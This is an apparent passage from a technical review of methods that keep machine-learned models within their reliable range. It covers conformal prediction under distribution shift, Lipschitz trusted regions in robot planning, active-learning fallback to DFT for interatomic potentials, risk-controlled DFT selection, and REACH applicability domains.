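A limit on W1 is easier to satisfy than one on W∞, because it restricts only the average movement, but it gives a much weaker guarantee. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* that coverage changes by at most √(2·H·W), where H is the highest density of the calibration scores and W is the W1 distance between the scores in calibration and in use. For a perfect model of the instrument, H is about 1.13, so W = 0.1 guarantees only 42% coverage. With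 the same W, coverage would be 87% if every score rose by 0.1, but could fall to about 60% if only scores just below the threshold rose.

They also train models to keep W small. On six datasets, this reduced the average gap between actual and target coverage to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. The test data were unknown mixtures of the training distributions, so the experiment did not test the method on data from outside those distributions.

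Prediction bands can achieve good coverage outside the training range in some cases. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) trained a model on 40 noisy values of x³ for x between −4 and 4 and tested it for x between −8 and 8. The model's prediction bands contained the observations even far outside the training range. The method chooses calibration points that span the full range of distances from the training data, so it needs known answers at those distances.

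### Trusted regions around the data

Conformal methods limit how often intervals miss, averaged over inputs. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, instead limit the error at every input in a region. They plan robot movements with a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and a command. Their bound uses the Lipschitz constant of the network's error, which is the difference between the true next state and the predicted one:

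error at a new input ≤ error at a data point + constant × distance between them.

If the error at a data point is 0.02, the constant is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.1, the model is safe to use within (0.1 − 0.02)/0.5 = 0.16 of that point. The trusted region is the union of the balls computed this way around all the data points. Outside it the model may still be accurate, but the bound no longer guarantees that the error is within the tolerance.

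The Lipschitz constant of the error is at most L + C, the sum of the constants of the model and the truth. It can be far smaller, because the model and the truth can rise steeply together while their difference hardly changes. Using the error's own constant can therefore give a larger region than L + C would, but the user has to measure that constant by comparing the model with the true system.

To estimate how fast the model's error can change within the region, Knuth and colleagues draw random pairs of inputs and divide the difference in error by the distance between the inputs. They record the largest ratio in each batch of pairs, then fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima. Their estimate of the maximum rate of change, called the Lipschitz constant, is that limit plus a margin, chosen so that the estimate is at least as large as the true constant with probability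 97.5%. The full method needs three such constants, and the probability that all three estimates are large enough is about 93%. These probabilities are exact only for infinitely large batches.

Underestimating the constant makes the region too large. If the true constant in the example is 1 instead of 0.5, the safe radius is 0.08, and the error at a distance of 0.16 could be 0.18, almost twice the tolerance. The method would not detect this. An underestimate is most likely when the error changes sharply in a small area that the random pairs miss, as the posterior of the two-valued X does near a reading of 0.

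A robot can also leave the region by accident, because its true next state differs from the predicted one. The planner therefore keeps every planned step at least one error bound away from the edge. It also checks that, at each step, a corrective command can bring the robot back to the plan, which requires at least as many controls as state variables. The method assumes that the true system has no randomness.

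In simulations, the robots stayed within the bounds. The table gives their largest distance from the plan with corrective commands, averaged over runs. The ordinary planner used no trusted region and did not check for corrective commands.

| System | Error bound | Planner with trusted region | Ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 0.215 | 0.099 | 8.7 |
| Drone with four rotors | 0.134 | 0.003 | 10.6 |
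| Robot arm with seven joints | 0.111 | 0.010 | 0.090 |

The drone also avoided every obstacle in 500 runs. However, the trusted region was not enough by itself in the two-dimensional system, where plans inside it failed without corrective commands and their largest error averaged 12.8.

Covering a high-dimensional space with small balls takes a lot of data. The drone's model has twelve inputs, six for state and six for commands. Covering a twelve-dimensional unit cube would take at least 2.7 billion balls of radius 0.16. Knuth and colleagues reduce the problem by covering only the region relevant to the task. They trained the drone's model on 9 million examples from flight close to hovering.

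### Returning to the exact calculation

When an input is outside the trusted region or has a high detection score, a user can turn to a slower, trusted method and add its answer to the training data. This is common in molecular dynamics, which simulates the movement of atoms in small time steps. The trusted method is usually density functional theory (DFT), which calculates forces from the behaviour of electrons. A learned model predicts these forces far faster. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews methods that switch between the two. At each time step, the program computes an uncertainty score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program pauses the simulation, calculates the forces with DFT, retrains the model on the result and resumes the simulation.

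Falling back to the trusted model only when a detection score triggers it can save a lot of computation. In a simulation of 128 lithium atoms at the melting temperature, this method needed about 50 additional DFT calculations, and the simulation ran for half a microsecond without failing. A version that called DFT every 100 steps used 1,500 additional calculations and still failed after 150 picoseconds, less than a thousandth as long.

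The lithium study also measured the effect of the threshold. The study's score estimates how much a new arrangement of atoms would enlarge the range spanned by the training data, and values above 1 indicate extrapolation. Raising the threshold from 1 to 11 cut the number of DFT calculations from 3,712 to 397. The typical force error stayed at about 0.015 electronvolts per ångström, but the maximum error rose, so typical errors alone would not have revealed the loss of accuracy.

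The trained model can then run simulations that are too large for DFT. In a study of silver iodide, 39 DFT calculations on a 48-atom cell were enough to train a model that simulated 10,976 atoms. It reproduced the sharp increase in silver movement between 400 and 450 kelvin, close to the known transition at 420 kelvin. It estimated the energy barrier to that movement at 0.107 electronvolts, compared with 0.114 from DFT-based simulation and 0.093 from experiment.

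Fallback during such a large simulation is harder. *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) points out that the computation DFT needs grows faster than the number of atoms, so a program cannot simply run DFT on thousands or millions of them. If the computation grows with the cube of the number of atoms, a calculation on 10,976 atoms takes about 12 million times as much as one on 48. One solution is to cut out a neighbourhood of about 100 atoms around the uncertain ones and run DFT on that. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a study of a crystal defect in tungsten that needed only 20 to 40 such pieces. The study predicted that moving the defect would take a stress of 2.29 gigapascals, which was within the range of earlier DFT estimates.

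These results were measured on particular systems and are not a guarantee. The loop corrects only arrangements that the simulation visits and the score flags. In a simulation of a molecule at 350 kelvin, ordinary sampling produced no proton transfers from one part of the molecule to another, whereas sampling steered towards uncertain arrangements produced 90. In another study, models of 112 materials had very low test errors, but about 9% were qualitatively wrong about rare events. For example, a model of copper iodide missed a defect that forms spontaneously. About 300 additional DFT calculations, chosen by a score that favoured uncertain but physically plausible arrangements, corrected the errors.

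Retraining also invalidates the old conformal threshold, because the new model produces different scores. The arrangements that triggered DFT cannot serve as the new calibration set, because they are unusually difficult and so not exchangeable with ordinary ones. A user needs fresh, representative cases for calibration after each round of retraining.

### Fallback with a limit on the remaining error

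*Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ryu, Jung and colleagues, 2026) combines fallback with a conformal guarantee. It pairs a fixed force model with a smaller network that estimates the force model's error from the arrangement of atoms. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, density functional theory (DFT) replaces the force model for that arrangement. The user chooses how much of the force model's average error per molecule may remain, such as 30%.

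The method sets the threshold using n calibration molecules with known DFT answers. For each candidate threshold, it adds up the error that would remain in these molecules, adds the largest possible error for one more molecule, and divides by n + 1. It chooses the highest threshold that keeps this result within the limit. Suppose the average error per molecule is 0.1, the largest possible error is 1, and the user allows 30% of the average error to remain, so the limit is 0.03. With 99 calibration molecules, the remaining errors may add up to at most 2, because (2 + 1)/100 = 0.03. With 32 or fewer, the error added for the extra molecule is enough to exceed the limit, so every molecule goes to DFT.

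The guarantee holds no matter how poor the error estimates are, but with poor estimates, more arrangements must be sent to DFT. The table gives the share of arrangements sent to DFT at the 30% limit, averaged over eight combinations of force model and dataset.

| Basis for choosing arrangements | Share sent to DFT |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 71.6% |
| Disagreement among three force models | 61.9% |
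| Estimated error | 57.8% |
| True error, if it were known | 54.4% |

The estimates came close to the best possible ranking, but the user still needed DFT for more than half of the arrangements. Disagreement between the force models did worst relative to the estimates when the models had learned from a different kind of DFT calculation than the one the user trusted. The models then shared many errors, which disagreement cannot detect. When the two kinds of calculation matched closely, a network trained on the disagreement signals did slightly better than the estimates.

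The guarantee assumes that the calibration molecules and the new molecules are exchangeable. Ryu and colleagues state that a threshold set on one collection has no guarantee on a different distribution. If the small network underestimates errors on unfamiliar molecules, the force model still handles their arrangements, and there is no warning that the limit no longer holds.

A guarantee on one kind of error may not cover the quantity a user needs. Suppose that two shapes of a molecule have true energies of 1.0 and 1.1, and the force model adds 0.3 to both. It predicts 1.3 and 1.4, so it still identifies the more stable shape. If the user recalculates only the second energy with DFT, the values become 1.3 and 1.1, which reverses the order. This happened in three of the eight combinations, where partial use of DFT identified the most stable shape less often than the force model alone. A user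 can apply the same method directly to such mistakes, but this changes the share of DFT calculations required.

Fallback also helps only if the trusted method is better on the inputs passed to it. DFT is itself an approximation, and Chepkasov and colleagues note that it can cause disagreements with experiment. The choice is even less clear in weather forecasting, where WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities for record heat than the physics ensemble in most of the comparisons.

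### A legal limit on the range of use

Regulators can require users to keep a model within a defined range. The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, does this for models that predict a substance's hazards from its molecular structure, many of them trained on measurements of other substances. Under Annex XI, a company may use such a prediction in place of a laboratory test only if the substance falls within the model's "applicability domain", among other conditions. For a substance outside the domain, the company needs other evidence, such as the test itself. The annex does not prescribe a formula for the domain or a maximum error within it, so the protection depends on how well the chosen boundary separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones.
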